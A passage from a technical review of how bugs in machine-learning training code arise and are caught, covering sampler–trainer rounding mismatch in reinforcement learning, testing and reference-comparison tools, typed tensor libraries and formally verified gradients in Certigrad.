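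FP16 is less convenient for very large models because their values may exceed its range. Sampling in FP32 and training in BF16 was also stable, but FP32 sampling was nearly three times slower than 16-bit sampling.

The strictest solution is to make the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit. Thinking Machines did this with batch-invariant kernels and trained a model without any correction. The run went smoothly, and the KL divergence between the two programs was exactly zero throughout. With ordinary kernels, an uncorrected run collapsed partway through, but a run with importance weights also went smoothly, so exact agreement was not necessary.

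In *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (October 2026), Ke, Cai and Wang looked for a way to make the sampler and the trainer agree closely enough using less compute. They studied the points at which a program rounds. If a program computes 256 + 1 − 256 and stores each intermediate result in BF16, it gets 0. If it keeps the intermediate result in FP32 and rounds only at the end, it gets 1. Compiling a model often merges several operations into one kernel that rounds fewer times. The researchers ran the sampler and the trainer in all four combinations of compiled and uncompiled code. Training was stable when both were compiled or neither was, and collapsed when only one was, so agreement between the programs mattered more than precision.

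They then changed where the trainer rounds, but only in the part of the network that encodes each token's position. This prevented collapse in every run on four models and slowed the training computation by only about 1 to 2%. On one model it lowered the average mismatch by just 3.4%. The average size of the mismatch is therefore a poor measure of whether the arithmetic is close enough, and where the error occurs seems to matter more. The evidence covers only mathematics problems and models related to Qwen.

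Even identical kernels leave one source of mismatch. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers often let the sampler continue with old weights while the trainer moves on, because waiting would leave expensive chips idle. Li and colleagues separate the two sources by evaluating the trainer's software at the sampler's older weights:

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\mu} = \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

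In the researchers' runs, the numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant, while the policy lag grew with each update. The two problems need different corrections. Score centering subtracts the unwanted pull towards or away from the sampler. With a sampler that used 8-bit arithmetic, it raised a small model's accuracy on Countdown from 26.4% to 46.5%, the same as training without a mismatch. With a sampler whose weights were up to 40 steps old, score centering alone reached only 12.2%, compared with 32.0% when combined with importance weights. These runs were short, and none of the corrections the researchers tried for the outdated sampler came close to 46.5%.

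### Reproducible but wrong

Deterministic software gives the same result every time, whether or not the result is right. If OpenAI's faulty GPT-2 run had been deterministic, repeating it would have produced the same explicit text. When Feng and colleagues repeated a training run in the same configuration, all five repetitions matched bit for bit. The share of admitted failures was therefore repeatable, but that was no reason to prefer this configuration to one with a very different share.

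Bitwise agreement between a sampler and a trainer has the same limitation. Engineers usually achieve it by making both programs use the same kernels, so an error in a shared kernel affects both equally and the comparison doesn't reveal it. Conversely, a run with harmless rounding noise can optimise the intended objective without being repeatable.

Determinism is still useful for finding errors. If two runs should match to the last bit, any difference means that something is wrong, perhaps a faulty chip. Without determinism, an engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept as rounding, and a bug with a smaller effect can go unnoticed. Thinking Machines criticises the habit of loosening this tolerance when a test fails.

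Qiu and Yao made their experiments partly repeatable by recording the exact sequence of data batches that had led to one explosion and using it in all of them. When a change to the kernel prevented the explosion, they could rule out a lucky choice of data. This let them trace the failure from the loss curve to the rounding of a single sum.

*Miles v0.1* describes another use of exact comparison, an optional check that fills the sampler's memory with random numbers, copies the trainer's weights into it, and by default requires every copied weight to match bit for bit. If the transfer skips a weight, the random number remains and the check fails. *Miles v0.1* recommends the check for debugging and validation. It runs automatically only in Miles's own tests, so it adds no overhead to ordinary training runs.

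## What do tests and reference implementations catch?

A large share of the known bugs in training software are silent, meaning they produce wrong results without a crash. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of four deep-learning frameworks in which 24.3% of 1,000 repaired bugs were silent. Plumbline, a checking system at Amazon, found 61 problems in September and October 2026 in three frameworks that engineers were testing with five language models. Of these, 32 were silent, and at least 16 of the silent ones were in runs that had passed a check for stable training. In one case, a loading error transposed a matrix in each of the 32 experts of gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so transposing them did not change their shapes. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but then it fell and the run passed.

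*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) studied 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, which all split training over many chips. The three most common symptoms were crashes, failed builds, and wrong output from programs that otherwise ran normally. Developers fixed 48% of the bugs by changing ten lines or fewer.

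Most real silent bugs seem to be outside the definition of the model. *torchtest2* classifies 28 PyTorch problems posted on Stack Overflow. Thirteen caused an error message, six were questions rather than bugs, and nine were silent. Six of the nine silent bugs were in places like the data pipeline, where one program shuffled the inputs and the labels independently. If we add the 18 errors that Jiang, Zhou and colleagues released, a tool that examines only the model could not catch 21 of the 27.

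### Checking the model and the run

The torchtest2 tool runs 18 checks on a single batch, usually in about a second, including whether every trainable weight receives a gradient and whether every input affects the output. Its developer planted 17 kinds of bug in 191 models that weren't used to develop the tool. It caught 78% of the planted bugs, compared with 48% for a monitor that tracked the loss, gradients and weights over 100 training steps. Training on one batch until the loss drops, a check programmers often recommend, caught only 22%. A model can memorise a batch even if it doesn't apply its attention mask, which marks the padding it should skip, or if the examples in the batch influence each other.

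The tool also flagged 11 of the 191 unmodified models. Some of these were false alarms, but three models in the Hugging Face library did ignore the mask, so padding changed their predictions.

TrainCheck, built by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, covers more of the training program. It learns rules from healthy runs and checks them while another run is in progress. To learn the rules, it records function calls and weight changes during short runs of trusted programs, such as tutorials, then proposes rules from a few templates. A rule may require two values to stay equal, one event to happen during another (an optimiser step should change the weights), or some functions to run in a certain order. For each proposed rule, TrainCheck collects cases where the rule held and cases where it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

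The BLOOM error shows why the conditions matter. The relevant rule is that different chips should hold the same values for a parameter. In the healthy run, the rule failed 38 times for every time it held, because most parameters were deliberately split across chips. A method that kept only frequently true rules would have discarded it. From a run on only two chips, TrainCheck found that the rule always held for parameters marked as unsplit, which were the ones whose copies diverged in BLOOM.

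TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 real errors within one training step, while existing methods detected only two, according to a University of Michigan announcement (2025). It also found six new bugs in popular libraries. All 20 errors had known, reproducible causes, so the detection rate may be lower for errors nobody has diagnosed. TrainCheck would probably miss a flipped reward sign, because the optimiser would still change the weights, the model's copies would still match and the functions would still run in the right order.

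In their March 2026 talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang said that training teams still relied on coarse, noisy signals.

### Tests with a known answer

For a nudge of size $h$, the usual test of gradient code estimates the slope as

$$\frac{f(x+h)-f(x-h)}{2h}$$

The function $\ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$ has a slope of 5.5 in $x_1$ at $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 5$. With precise arithmetic, a finite-difference test that moves $x_1$ by 0.001 in each direction estimates this slope as 5.50000004. In BF16, both 2.001 and 1.999 round to 2, so the test would return 0. torchtest2 therefore runs the test on a 64-bit copy of the model. This makes the test reliable, but it no longer covers the 16-bit kernels that the real run uses, so it could not reveal the biased rounding in FlashAttention.

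The test can also confirm a wrong gradient if the program samples answers. Suppose a programmer puts the estimator $k_1$ in the loss to penalise drift from the original model. If the tester keeps the sampled answers fixed, finite differences agree with automatic differentiation, because both ignore how the weights affect which answers come up. With only two possible answers, as in the earlier example, the tester can sum over both instead of sampling, and nudging the weight then gives the correct slope of the KL divergence. The program's average gradient differs from this slope whether the loss uses $k_1$ or $k_3$, so the test exposes both errors.

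A two-option choice is also a good test of a whole reinforcement-learning program, and it runs in seconds. Option A earns a reward of 1, option B earns 0, and the model starts at 50% for each. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, ten updates raise the probability of A to 87%. If a bug flips the gradient's sign, the same number of updates lowers it to 13%.

A KL penalty makes the toy problem more informative. If $\beta$ is 0.5 and the original model is indifferent between the options, the correct optimum gives A a probability of $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. Different bugs lead to different results:

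| Program | Final probability of A |
|---|---|
| Correct | 88% |
| Whole reward negated, including the penalty | 0% |
| Reward negated, penalty flipped back (the likely GPT-2 bug) | 12% |
| Only the penalty flipped | 100% |
| $k_1$ differentiated in the loss | 100% |
| $k_3$ differentiated in the loss | 81% |

Checking that the reward rises would catch only the errors in the second and third rows, while comparing the result with the known optimum catches all five. But the toy problem has to use the same reward code as the real run, or it won't test the line where the sign flipped. It also needs answers of different lengths, because if every answer is one token long, dividing by the length changes nothing and the test misses the length bias.

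### Relations between two runs

Nobody knows a large model's correct output in advance, but a tester may know how two outputs should be related. For example, splitting a batch into more mini-batches shouldn't change its gradient. Checking this would have exposed the averaging bug in Transformers, provided the texts had different lengths. Similarly, the noninterference test for reward code changes only the model's reasoning and checks that the reward stays the same.

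torchtest2 replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and checks that the outputs for all the other examples stay the same. This exposed a bug in GCViT, an image classifier in the widely used library timm. The model divides each image into windows, and every window needs a copy of some data about its own image. For two images with two windows each, the copies should come in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, but the code produced 0, 1, 0, 1. Some windows therefore received data about the wrong image, and a prediction could depend on which other images were in the batch.

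Wen and colleagues use relations to test the saving and loading of models. They train for one step with a learning rate of 0 and export the result, which should be identical to the original model. They also save a run, resume it and compare the two states bit for bit. One framework lost the optimiser's step count when it resumed training GLM-5.3-Flash. The loss then differed from that of an uninterrupted run by up to 3.7%, whereas the losses of repeated uninterrupted runs differed from each other by at most 0.02%.

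Some of the relations that tests check are too weak to catch many bugs. Many testing tools run an operation on both a CPU and a GPU and compare the results. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues found that this comparison missed 96% of the silent PyTorch bugs their own tool had discovered. A mistake in the logic often gives the same wrong result on both chips.

### Comparing each step with a reference

A reference implementation is a simple, trusted version of a computation. For distributed training, the natural choice is the same model trained on one chip, where there are no partial results to exchange. Jiang, Fu and colleagues built TTrace to compare distributed training runs against this reference.

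The developer chooses a version of the model small enough for one chip and writes short annotations that describe how the framework splits each tensor, or array of numbers. TTrace gives both programs the same weights and data and runs one training step. It records the inputs and outputs of each module (a layer or part of one), the gradients, and the updated weights. It then joins the pieces from different chips and compares each complete tensor with its counterpart. Some bugs show up as soon as it joins the pieces. If two chips have different values for a gradient that should be the same on both, the program has probably skipped an exchange between them.

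An error in an early module also changes the outputs of later modules that work correctly. To find the source, TTrace can overwrite every module's inputs to match in both programs. Any module whose output still differs is suspect. This method located the bug that made a model look up the wrong word representations. TTrace detected that bug in 54 seconds, whereas it had taken hours to show up in the loss curve.

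Correct programs also differ slightly, because distributed training changes the order of additions. TTrace measures the relative difference between tensors $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{\lVert A-B\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. To set the tolerance, it runs the reference twice, the second time with tiny random changes to the input. These changes are about the size of machine epsilon, the relative error from a single rounding. The difference between the two runs shows how much the network amplifies rounding errors by the time they reach each tensor, so each tensor gets its own threshold.

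Jiang, Fu and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument for this method. If no layer amplifies small changes much, the expected relative error after $L$ layers is roughly proportional to $L$ times machine epsilon. They proved that transformer layers are very likely to have this property when training begins, but layers in a trained network could lack it. In their experiments with 128 layers, errors from correct distributed code stayed around machine epsilon, while two bugs caused errors about 100 times as large.

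TTrace detected all 11 known bugs reproduced from Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two NVIDIA libraries. One scaled the loss wrongly in data-parallel training, and another stopped the parameters from updating. Tests of newer releases revealed three more bugs, all of which NVIDIA confirmed.

One of the new bugs gave wrong gradients when tensor parallelism was combined with context parallelism, which splits long texts across chips. Tests that change one setting at a time can miss a bug like this. With ten on/off settings, there are ten ways to change one setting but 1,024 configurations in all. Testing every configuration still wouldn't cover every input, and a test of a single training step can't reveal an error that takes thousands of steps to build up.

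### How close is close enough?

The two bugs that Jiang, Fu and colleagues plotted were easy to tell apart from rounding, but the margin can be much smaller. Plumbline compares the gradients for each part of a network with those of a 32-bit reference. Its noise level is either the difference between two identical runs or the change in the reference when it uses 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is larger. A part fails if its error is more than four times the noise level. The largest error in runs without known defects was 3.44 times the noise level, and the smallest in defective runs that failed the check was 4.35 times. The 4.35 figure excludes defective runs that passed, so it doesn't show how many bugs the check misses.

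A lower threshold catches more bugs but raises more false alarms. In one torchtest2 experiment, mixing information between examples in the model DistilBERT changed the outputs by only 0.0000025, too little for the tool to detect. After the developer made the tool more sensitive, another model, LowFormer, failed because of harmless rounding in a faster, less precise arithmetic mode. The developer removed that false alarm by repeating suspicious comparisons in the more precise mode, but three planted bugs that had previously failed the check then produced only a warning or passed.

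A tolerance on the overall size of the error can also miss a small bias. Suppose 10,000 entries have independent rounding errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and a bug adds 0.1 to every entry. The overall size of the error grows by only 0.5%, because $\sqrt{1 + 0.1^2}$ is about 1.005. But the average error is now 0.1, ten times its standard error of 0.01, so checking the average too would expose the bias. An error like the one in FlashAttention, which is always in the same direction, is a good reason to run both tests.

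Whether a test catches a bug also depends on which numbers it compares. Wen and colleagues describe a run that stored its weights in BF16 and used a learning rate of 0.000005. Of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same, although the loss looked normal. Near 0.02, neighbouring BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.000005 disappears when the chip rounds the result. A test that compared the changes in the weights would catch this, even though the weights themselves would pass a test that allowed for BF16 rounding.

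### Comparing whole reinforcement-learning programs

*On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' common assumption that different implementations of an algorithm are interchangeable. The study compared five implementations of PPO on 56 Atari video games, using the same settings throughout and training five agents per game with each implementation. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and OpenAI's Baselines beat a professional human tester in half of their trials, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15%. The researchers suspected serious bugs in RLlib and Tianshou but focused on explaining the smaller differences among the other three.

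Those three implementations' scores differed significantly in nine games. One cause was the maximum episode length, which was longer in Baselines because it used a different games library. In *Atlantis*, Baselines averaged about 2.09 million points, compared with 0.88 million for Stable Baselines3 and 0.95 million for CleanRL. With the same limit as the others, its average fell to 0.85 million. This change removed the significant differences in three of the nine games. The implementations also clipped and averaged gradients differently, but switching these features off did not remove the differences in scores.

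The differences in six games remained unexplained. With 56 tests at the 5% significance level, about three would show a difference by chance even if the implementations were equivalent, so some of the six may be due to chance. The difference in *Chopper Command* is probably real, because Baselines scored about 900 points even after the correction, while the other two implementations scored between 5,500 and 6,100.

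Such differences can change a study's conclusions. Hundal and colleagues used a different implementation to repeat three experiments from a widely cited study of DDPG, another reinforcement-learning algorithm. The original study had found a best network size, reward scale and batch size, but only the batch size still performed best in the repeated experiments.

Comparing final scores can show that two programs differ, but finding the cause may take weeks of reading code. Comparing individual updates is more precise. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes a reproduction of the code that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 on human preferences. The new program's learning curves closely matched the original's. The developers also saved the prompts, answers and rewards from the original program and used them in the new one, so differences in the samples couldn't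 obscure differences in the updates.

This exposed a difference in the Adam optimiser. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that prevents division by zero. TensorFlow, the framework OpenAI had used, adds $\varepsilon$ at a different point in the formula from PyTorch. With Adam's usual settings, this makes the constant about 32 times smaller in PyTorch at the first step, so early updates can be much larger. After two passes through the recorded data, the estimated KL divergence from the starting model was 0.00037 in the original program and 0.0024 with PyTorch's Adam. When the developers wrote an optimiser that followed TensorFlow's formula, the divergence was again about 0.00037.

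Both formulas come from the paper that introduced Adam, so neither is a bug. The choice between them made little difference to performance with the small version of GPT-2, but with the largest version, PyTorch's Adam caused spikes in the KL divergence, up to 17.5 in one run. These spikes would have been hard to predict from a small model's learning curve.

The developers did not try to fully reproduce OpenAI's summarisation experiments. In a trial run, the reward went up, but the model did not learn to copy sentences as OpenAI's had. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, later reproduced results from OpenAI's follow-up work on summarisation and listed more than 20 implementation details that mattered.

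### Errors in the reference

Two programs can agree because they make the same mistake. The five PPO libraries that divided by the length of an answer shared a bias, so a test that only compared them with each other would have missed it. OpenAI's original code shuffled the data with the same random seed on every chip, which developers at Hugging Face suspected was a bug. A programmer trying to match the original has a reason to copy such a bug.

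Explanations of code can also contain errors. Hugging Face's post says the KL term discourages the model from drifting, but the formula in its explanation adds $\beta$ times the KL estimate to the reward instead of subtracting it. A programmer who followed that formula would reward the model for drifting.

Wen and colleagues try to avoid shared errors by taking their references from outside the code they are testing. They use the model's official release, an independent calculation or a result they can work out by hand. For the layers of a new model, they usually compare the framework with the Hugging Face implementation. If the framework runs that implementation, the comparison can't reveal a bug in it because the bug affects both sides. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had no Hugging Face implementation when they tested it. They could still compare the framework's settings with one another, but these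 all used the same new code. Plumbline therefore records those comparisons without passing or failing the model's layers.

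## What can typed tensor libraries rule out?

A type is a claim about a value. If software checks that claim before the program runs, the check can cover every possible input, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Some libraries instead check types while the program runs.

Most values in training code are tensors, which hold numbers arranged along one or more axes. A tensor's shape lists the lengths of its axes, so a batch of 32 texts with 512 tokens each has the shape (32, 512). Most libraries number the axes, so the programmer has to remember that axis 0 runs over the texts and axis 1 over the tokens. Other libraries name the axes.

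### The broadcasting bug

The widely used Python tensor libraries NumPy, PyTorch and JAX can combine tensors of different shapes by broadcasting. They line up the two shapes from the right, add axes of length 1 to the left of the shorter one, and stretch any axis of length 1 to match the corresponding axis. This lets a programmer add the same row of offsets to every row of a table with a single plus sign. But OpenMV's *Broadcasting*, a guide for programmers of small cameras, notes that tensors of shapes (5) and (5, 1) combine into a (5, 5) table, even if the programmer didn't intend it.

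Suppose a network makes one prediction for each of $N$ examples. Its last layer returns them with the shape ($N$, 1), but the targets have the shape ($N$). If a programmer subtracts one from the other by hand, the result is an $N \times N$ table that compares every prediction $p_i$ with every target $t_j$. Its mean square is

$$L = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(p_i - t_j)^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - \bar t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(t)$$

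where $\bar t$ is the average target. The variance of the targets doesn't depend on the weights, so training can lower $L$ only by moving every prediction towards $\bar t$.

With targets of 1, 2 and 6, the average is 3 and the variance is 4.67. Perfect predictions have a loss of 9.33, twice the loss of a model that always predicts 3. If the predictions all start at 0, the loss falls from 13.67 to 4.67 and levels off, which looks like ordinary learning on a hard problem. The program raises no error because the subtraction is legal.

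If the program draws new random batches, the model still learns a little about individual examples, because each example's own target is one of the $N$ in the average. With batches of 32, the best predictions vary only 1/32 as much as they should. They could still correlate perfectly with the targets, so a developer who checked only the correlation would miss the problem.

Haliax's developers, whose library builds networks with named axes, describe this mismatch as a source of bugs. The same mistake can affect a metric. In one of the nine silent Stack Overflow bugs that *torchtest2* classifies, the program computes accuracy on broadcast shapes. If two classes are equally common and a program compares every prediction with every label, a perfect classifier scores 50%.

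### Checking lengths and checking names

The jaxtyping library lets programmers declare tensor shapes in a Python function's signature. According to jaxtyping's *Array annotations*, an axis name used in two arguments must refer to the same length in both, unless the programmer adds a symbol that permits broadcasting. If a loss function declares its predictions and targets as "n", passing a tensor of shape ($N$, 1) stops the program because the tensor has one axis too many.

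A separate package performs the checks at runtime. jaxtyping's *Getting started* lists two popular ones: typeguard, which checks every argument in full, and beartype, which checks random pieces of arguments. With JAX's compiler, the shape checks run only while JAX records the program for compilation, so they don't slow the training steps. The programmer has to turn the checks on, either for one function or for a whole codebase (jaxtyping, *Runtime type checking*).

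Rousell and Muna-McQuay point out in *Dimspector*, a student project on shape inference, that jaxtyping checks shapes at function boundaries. It can therefore miss the broadcasting bug inside a function with accurate annotations. If the programmer declares the predictions as "n 1", the targets as "n" and the result as a single number, all three declarations are true. The $N \times N$ table is created inside the function and averaged to a single number before the function returns, so jaxtyping does not check its shape.

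Haliax identifies axes by name at every operation. If the predictions have the axes "batch" and "output" and the targets have the axis "batch", Haliax matches the two batch axes and returns the $N$ differences the programmer wanted, rather than rejecting the subtraction. According to Haliax's *Broadcasting*, two tensors must share at least one named axis, unless one of the tensors is a single number. If the programmer had called the targets' axis "example", the program would have stopped with an error.

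Names can also distinguish axes of equal length. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), a study of AI-written kernels, describes a kernel that the model Kimi K2.6 wrote for the hinge loss, a loss for two-way classification. The predictions form a 32,768 × 32,768 table, and there are 32,768 targets. PyTorch pairs each target with a column, but the kernel paired each target with a row. It ran 8.3 times as fast as the PyTorch version. A length check would accept both pairings. Comparing the outputs would hardly help, because on the benchmark's random data the two losses typically differ by only about 0.00001.

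The study counts the kernel as wrong because it differs from the reference program. However, the reference creates one target per example in the batch, and the rows are the examples, so the kernel may have used the pairing the benchmark's designer intended. Named axes would have shown which pairing was intended.

Named axes don't prevent a programmer from choosing the wrong axis. In attention, each token distributes weights that add up to 1 over the tokens it reads from. Haliax's example code calls the two axes "position" and "key_position", and normalises over the second. Normalising over the first would be a serious mistake, but Haliax would accept it because both axes exist. A reviewer would at least see a wrong axis name more easily than a wrong axis number.

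### Checking before the run

*Getting to the Point* (Paszke, Radul and colleagues, 2021) describes Dex, a programming language that treats an array as a function from indices to values. An array's type includes its set of valid indices, so an array of type `n=>Float` holds one number for each index in `n`. Addition requires two values of the same type. Applied to subtraction, that rule rejects the broadcasting bug before the program runs. To subtract targets from predictions, the programmer writes a loop that uses the same index `i` to select an element from each array.

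Dex also rejects some correct programs. In an example from the slides for *Getting to the Point*, a programmer defines two variables, each as 2 + 3, and makes an array of each length. Dex rejects the sum of the arrays because it does not infer that the two lengths are equal.

Dependent types raise the same difficulty in a more general form. They can include values such as lengths, so `Mat m n` is the type of matrices with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Matrix multiplication takes a `Mat p q` and a `Mat q r` and returns a `Mat p r`, for any $p$, $q$ and $r$. In *Compile-Time Tensor Shape Checking via Staged Shape-Dependent Types*, Suwa and Igarashi (2026) describe a program that stacks matrices of $m$, $k$ and $m$ rows and multiplies the result by a matrix with $k + 2m$ columns. The shapes fit, but the type checker must establish that $m + k + m = k + 2m$. In a language modelled on Idris, which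 has dependent types, the programmer proves this as a separate lemma. A small change to the program may mean rewriting such proofs.

Suwa and Igarashi avoid the proofs by splitting the program into two stages. The first stage runs with actual lengths, say $m = 2$ and $k = 1$, checks that both sides equal 5, and generates a program for those sizes. The second stage does the computationally heavy tensor work. They proved that the generated program cannot have a shape mismatch. The guarantee covers only the chosen sizes, but a training run usually has fixed sizes. Their prototype checked ten example programs that they translated from an existing library.

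The type checker Pyrefly can check tensor shapes in ordinary Python code. According to its *Tensor Shapes in the Type System* (2026), Pyrefly simplifies two length expressions and compares the results, without calling a general-purpose solver. It can leave unknown lengths unchecked. Its developers used AI agents to add annotations to existing models, and most models needed no more than two attempts.

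A checker that models broadcasting accurately will accept the bug. Pyrefly should infer that the difference has the shape ($N$, $N$) and show this in the editor, but it should report an error only if an annotation requires a different shape. Some designs restrict broadcasting itself. TorchLean, a framework for proofs about neural networks, makes broadcasting an explicit operation (George, Cruden and colleagues, *TorchLean*, 2026). *Broadcasting Is an Order*, by lukstafi, describes a design in which an axis will not stretch if the programmer has explicitly given it length 1.

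| Design | Example | When it checks | Predictions ($N$, 1) minus targets ($N$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time annotations | jaxtyping | When an annotated function runs | Error, if the annotations require equal shapes |
| Named axes | Haliax | At each operation in the run | The $N$ intended differences |
| Shape inference | Pyrefly | Before the run | An $N \times N$ table, visible in the editor |
| Typed indices | Dex | Before the run | Error |
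| Dependent types | Idris | Before the run | Error, unless the type of subtraction allows broadcasting |

### How often shapes go wrong

Shape errors are common, but most of the evidence concerns errors that crash. *An Empirical Study on Tensor Shape Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Wu, Shen and Chen, 2021) calls shape faults the most common fault in programs that misuse deep-learning libraries. *DeepGroundRepair* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the same researchers' earlier analysis of 3,677 failures in deep-learning code written by eight language models, in which shape mismatches caused 77% of the execution failures on average. In a typical case, a layer expected 25,088 inputs and received 401,408.

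Neither figure measures how many shape errors are silent. Wu and colleagues collected 146 faulty programs and included only those that crashed, and Ma and colleagues' figure covers only failed executions. In the torchtest2 collection, one of the nine silent bugs involved shapes, but nine is too few for a reliable estimate.

Types are still useful for catching errors that cause crashes, because a crash can come late in a run. *A Static Analyzer for Detecting Tensor Shape Errors* (Jhoo, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that assumes every mini-batch has 64 examples. If the size of the dataset isn't a multiple of 64, the last mini-batch is smaller and the program crashes after it has processed all the others. The paper's tool, PyTea, follows the possible paths through a program, collects the conditions that each operation places on its shapes, and uses a solver to check whether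 an input could violate them. It found errors of this kind within seconds, but it would not catch the broadcasting bug, which violates none of these conditions.

Usage figures are scarce. In the 2026 talk, Pyrefly's developers said that programmers normally write shapes in comments, which no software checks, and that jaxtyping was probably the most popular checker. Google's Kauldron library builds on jaxtyping, as Kauldron's *Type Annotations and Shape checking* shows. Levanter's developers have used their training library, which is built on Haliax, for models of up to 70 billion parameters, so named axes can work at that scale. Pyrefly's shape support is experimental, and Google Research's *dex-lang* (2019) calls Dex a research language.

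### Types for direction

A reward and its negative are both single numbers, so a shape checker would have accepted the flipped sign in OpenAI's GPT-2 run. It would also accept the naive average of mini-batch losses, the division by answer length and all three KL estimators, because their results have the correct shape.

Types can describe more than shape. *Type Checking*, part of the documentation for unxt, a library for physical quantities, describes an optional type that includes a quantity's physical dimension. With this type, a function that computes a velocity can require a length and a time, and reject them in the wrong order. Checking units would help less with a training loss, because a wrong value can have the right units. In the earlier example of two mini-batches, the correct average of 1.2 and the naive average of 2.0 were both in nats per token. Units don't record direction either,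 since 3 metres and −3 metres are both lengths.

A hypothetical pair of types could record direction. Let a `Reward` be a number that training should raise and a `Cost` a number that it should lower, with these rules:

- Negating a `Reward` gives a `Cost`, and negating a `Cost` gives a `Reward`.
- A `Reward` minus a `Cost` is a `Reward`.
- Adding a `Reward` to a `Cost` is an error.
- The optimiser, which minimises, accepts only a `Cost`.

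If a programmer left out the minus sign in OpenAI's teaching code, the optimiser would receive a `Reward` and the type checker would report an error. The checker would also reject the formula in Hugging Face's explanation of the GPT-2 code, because the formula adds the KL penalty to the reward. It might have caught the GPT-2 bug too, depending on where the refactor added the stray minus sign. The checker would have rejected a minus sign added after the program labelled the number as a `Reward`, but accepted one added before. OpenAI has published code from the project but not the version with the bug, so outsiders can't tell which happened.

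The weak point is the line where a plain number becomes a `Reward` or a `Cost`, because the checker cannot verify that the programmer chose the right label. A programmer who writes $\log(\rho/\pi)$ instead of $\log(\pi/\rho)$ and labels the result a `Cost` reverses the penalty without causing a type error. Multiplying a `Cost` by −0.1 also reverses it, so coefficients would need a type that allows only positive numbers. These types would also not catch the bug in the optimal-transport code that penalised the wrong side of zero, since the correct and faulty penalties are both costs.

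### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Types are better suited to noninterference, the property that was at risk when reward code at Anthropic and OpenAI received the models' reasoning. A developer could require every training environment to supply a reward function of the type

$$\texttt{Task} \times \texttt{Answer} \to \texttt{Reward}$$

in a language where functions can use nothing but their arguments. Such a function cannot depend on the reasoning except through the answer. This would cover environments too rare to turn up in a random sample of episodes, and it would apply to every team that builds them. Python offers no such protection, because a Python function can also read files, logs and shared variables.

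`Answer` would have to be a distinct type. If it were just another name for text, a programmer could pass in the whole transcript and the type checker would accept it. Only one function should be able to create an `Answer`, by removing the reasoning from the model's output. Programmers would then have to trust that function to work correctly. If it looks for a marker at the end of the reasoning and the model omits it, the reasoning could end up in the answer.

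Information-flow types are more flexible. The programmer labels the reasoning as private, and the checker extends the label to anything computed from it, including a value that depends on it only through an "if" statement. A reward with a private label is an error. Some languages for ordinary software have these types, including Jif, an extension of Java. Using one for reward code is a proposal and would take some work, because graders are often separate programs on other machines and the labels would have to follow the data there.

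Developers would also need exceptions, for example to penalize a model for long reasoning. The token count comes from the private text, so the checker would reject the penalty until somebody explicitly released the count. An auditor could then read the list of exceptions instead of all the reward code, but the checker could not show whether an exception was wise.

Dependent types could also include the written objective. A programmer could declare that a function returns the total loss divided by the total number of tokens, and the checker would reject the naive average. But it would accept the correct version only if someone proved that the code equals the formula for every way of splitting the batch.

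## What has been proved about training code?

*Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (Selsam, Liang and Dill, 2017) describes Certigrad, the first machine-learning system to come with a machine-checked proof that its gradients are correct. Certigrad is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so the program, its specification and the proof could all be in one language.

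### Certigrad

Certigrad trains models that make random choices as they compute. Such a model is a graph of operations, some of which draw random numbers, and its loss is the average cost over all possible draws. Computing that average exactly is usually impossible, so the program makes one set of draws and computes a gradient from it. Selsam and colleagues proved that this sampled gradient is correct on average:

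$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(g,X)\big]$$

Here $g$ is the graph, $\theta$ is the parameters, $X$ is the list of values at the nodes in one run, and bprop is Certigrad's backpropagation code. On the right-hand side, a change in $\theta$ affects both the loss for each outcome and how often it occurs. Code that ignores the second effect, as a program does when it differentiates a sampled KL estimate in the loss, cannot satisfy the equation.

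Trying to prove a false statement is a good way to find bugs. Selsam and colleagues give the example of softplus, the function $\ln(1+e^x)$. A programmer mistakenly writes its derivative as $1/(1+e^x)$ and tries to prove this correct. Lean applies the known rules of calculus and leaves one equation to prove:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

The equation is false for almost every $x$, so the proof can't be finished. The equation's right-hand side is the correct derivative, so the failed proof also shows how to fix the mistake. A test at $x = 0$ would have missed it, because both sides equal 0.5 there. At $x = 2$, the left side is 0.12 and the right side is 0.88.

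Another of their examples is a sign error. Suppose a program needs the average log-density that a standard normal distribution gives to samples from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. In one dimension, the answer is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\sigma^2 + \mu^2 + \ln 2\pi\big)$$

but the programmer gets $-\mu^2$ inside the brackets. If training maximises this quantity, the correct formula pulls the mean towards zero and the faulty one pushes it away. Comparing the formula with a simulation would show that something was wrong, but the programmer would still have to find the faulty step in the algebra. A proof assistant would reject that step.

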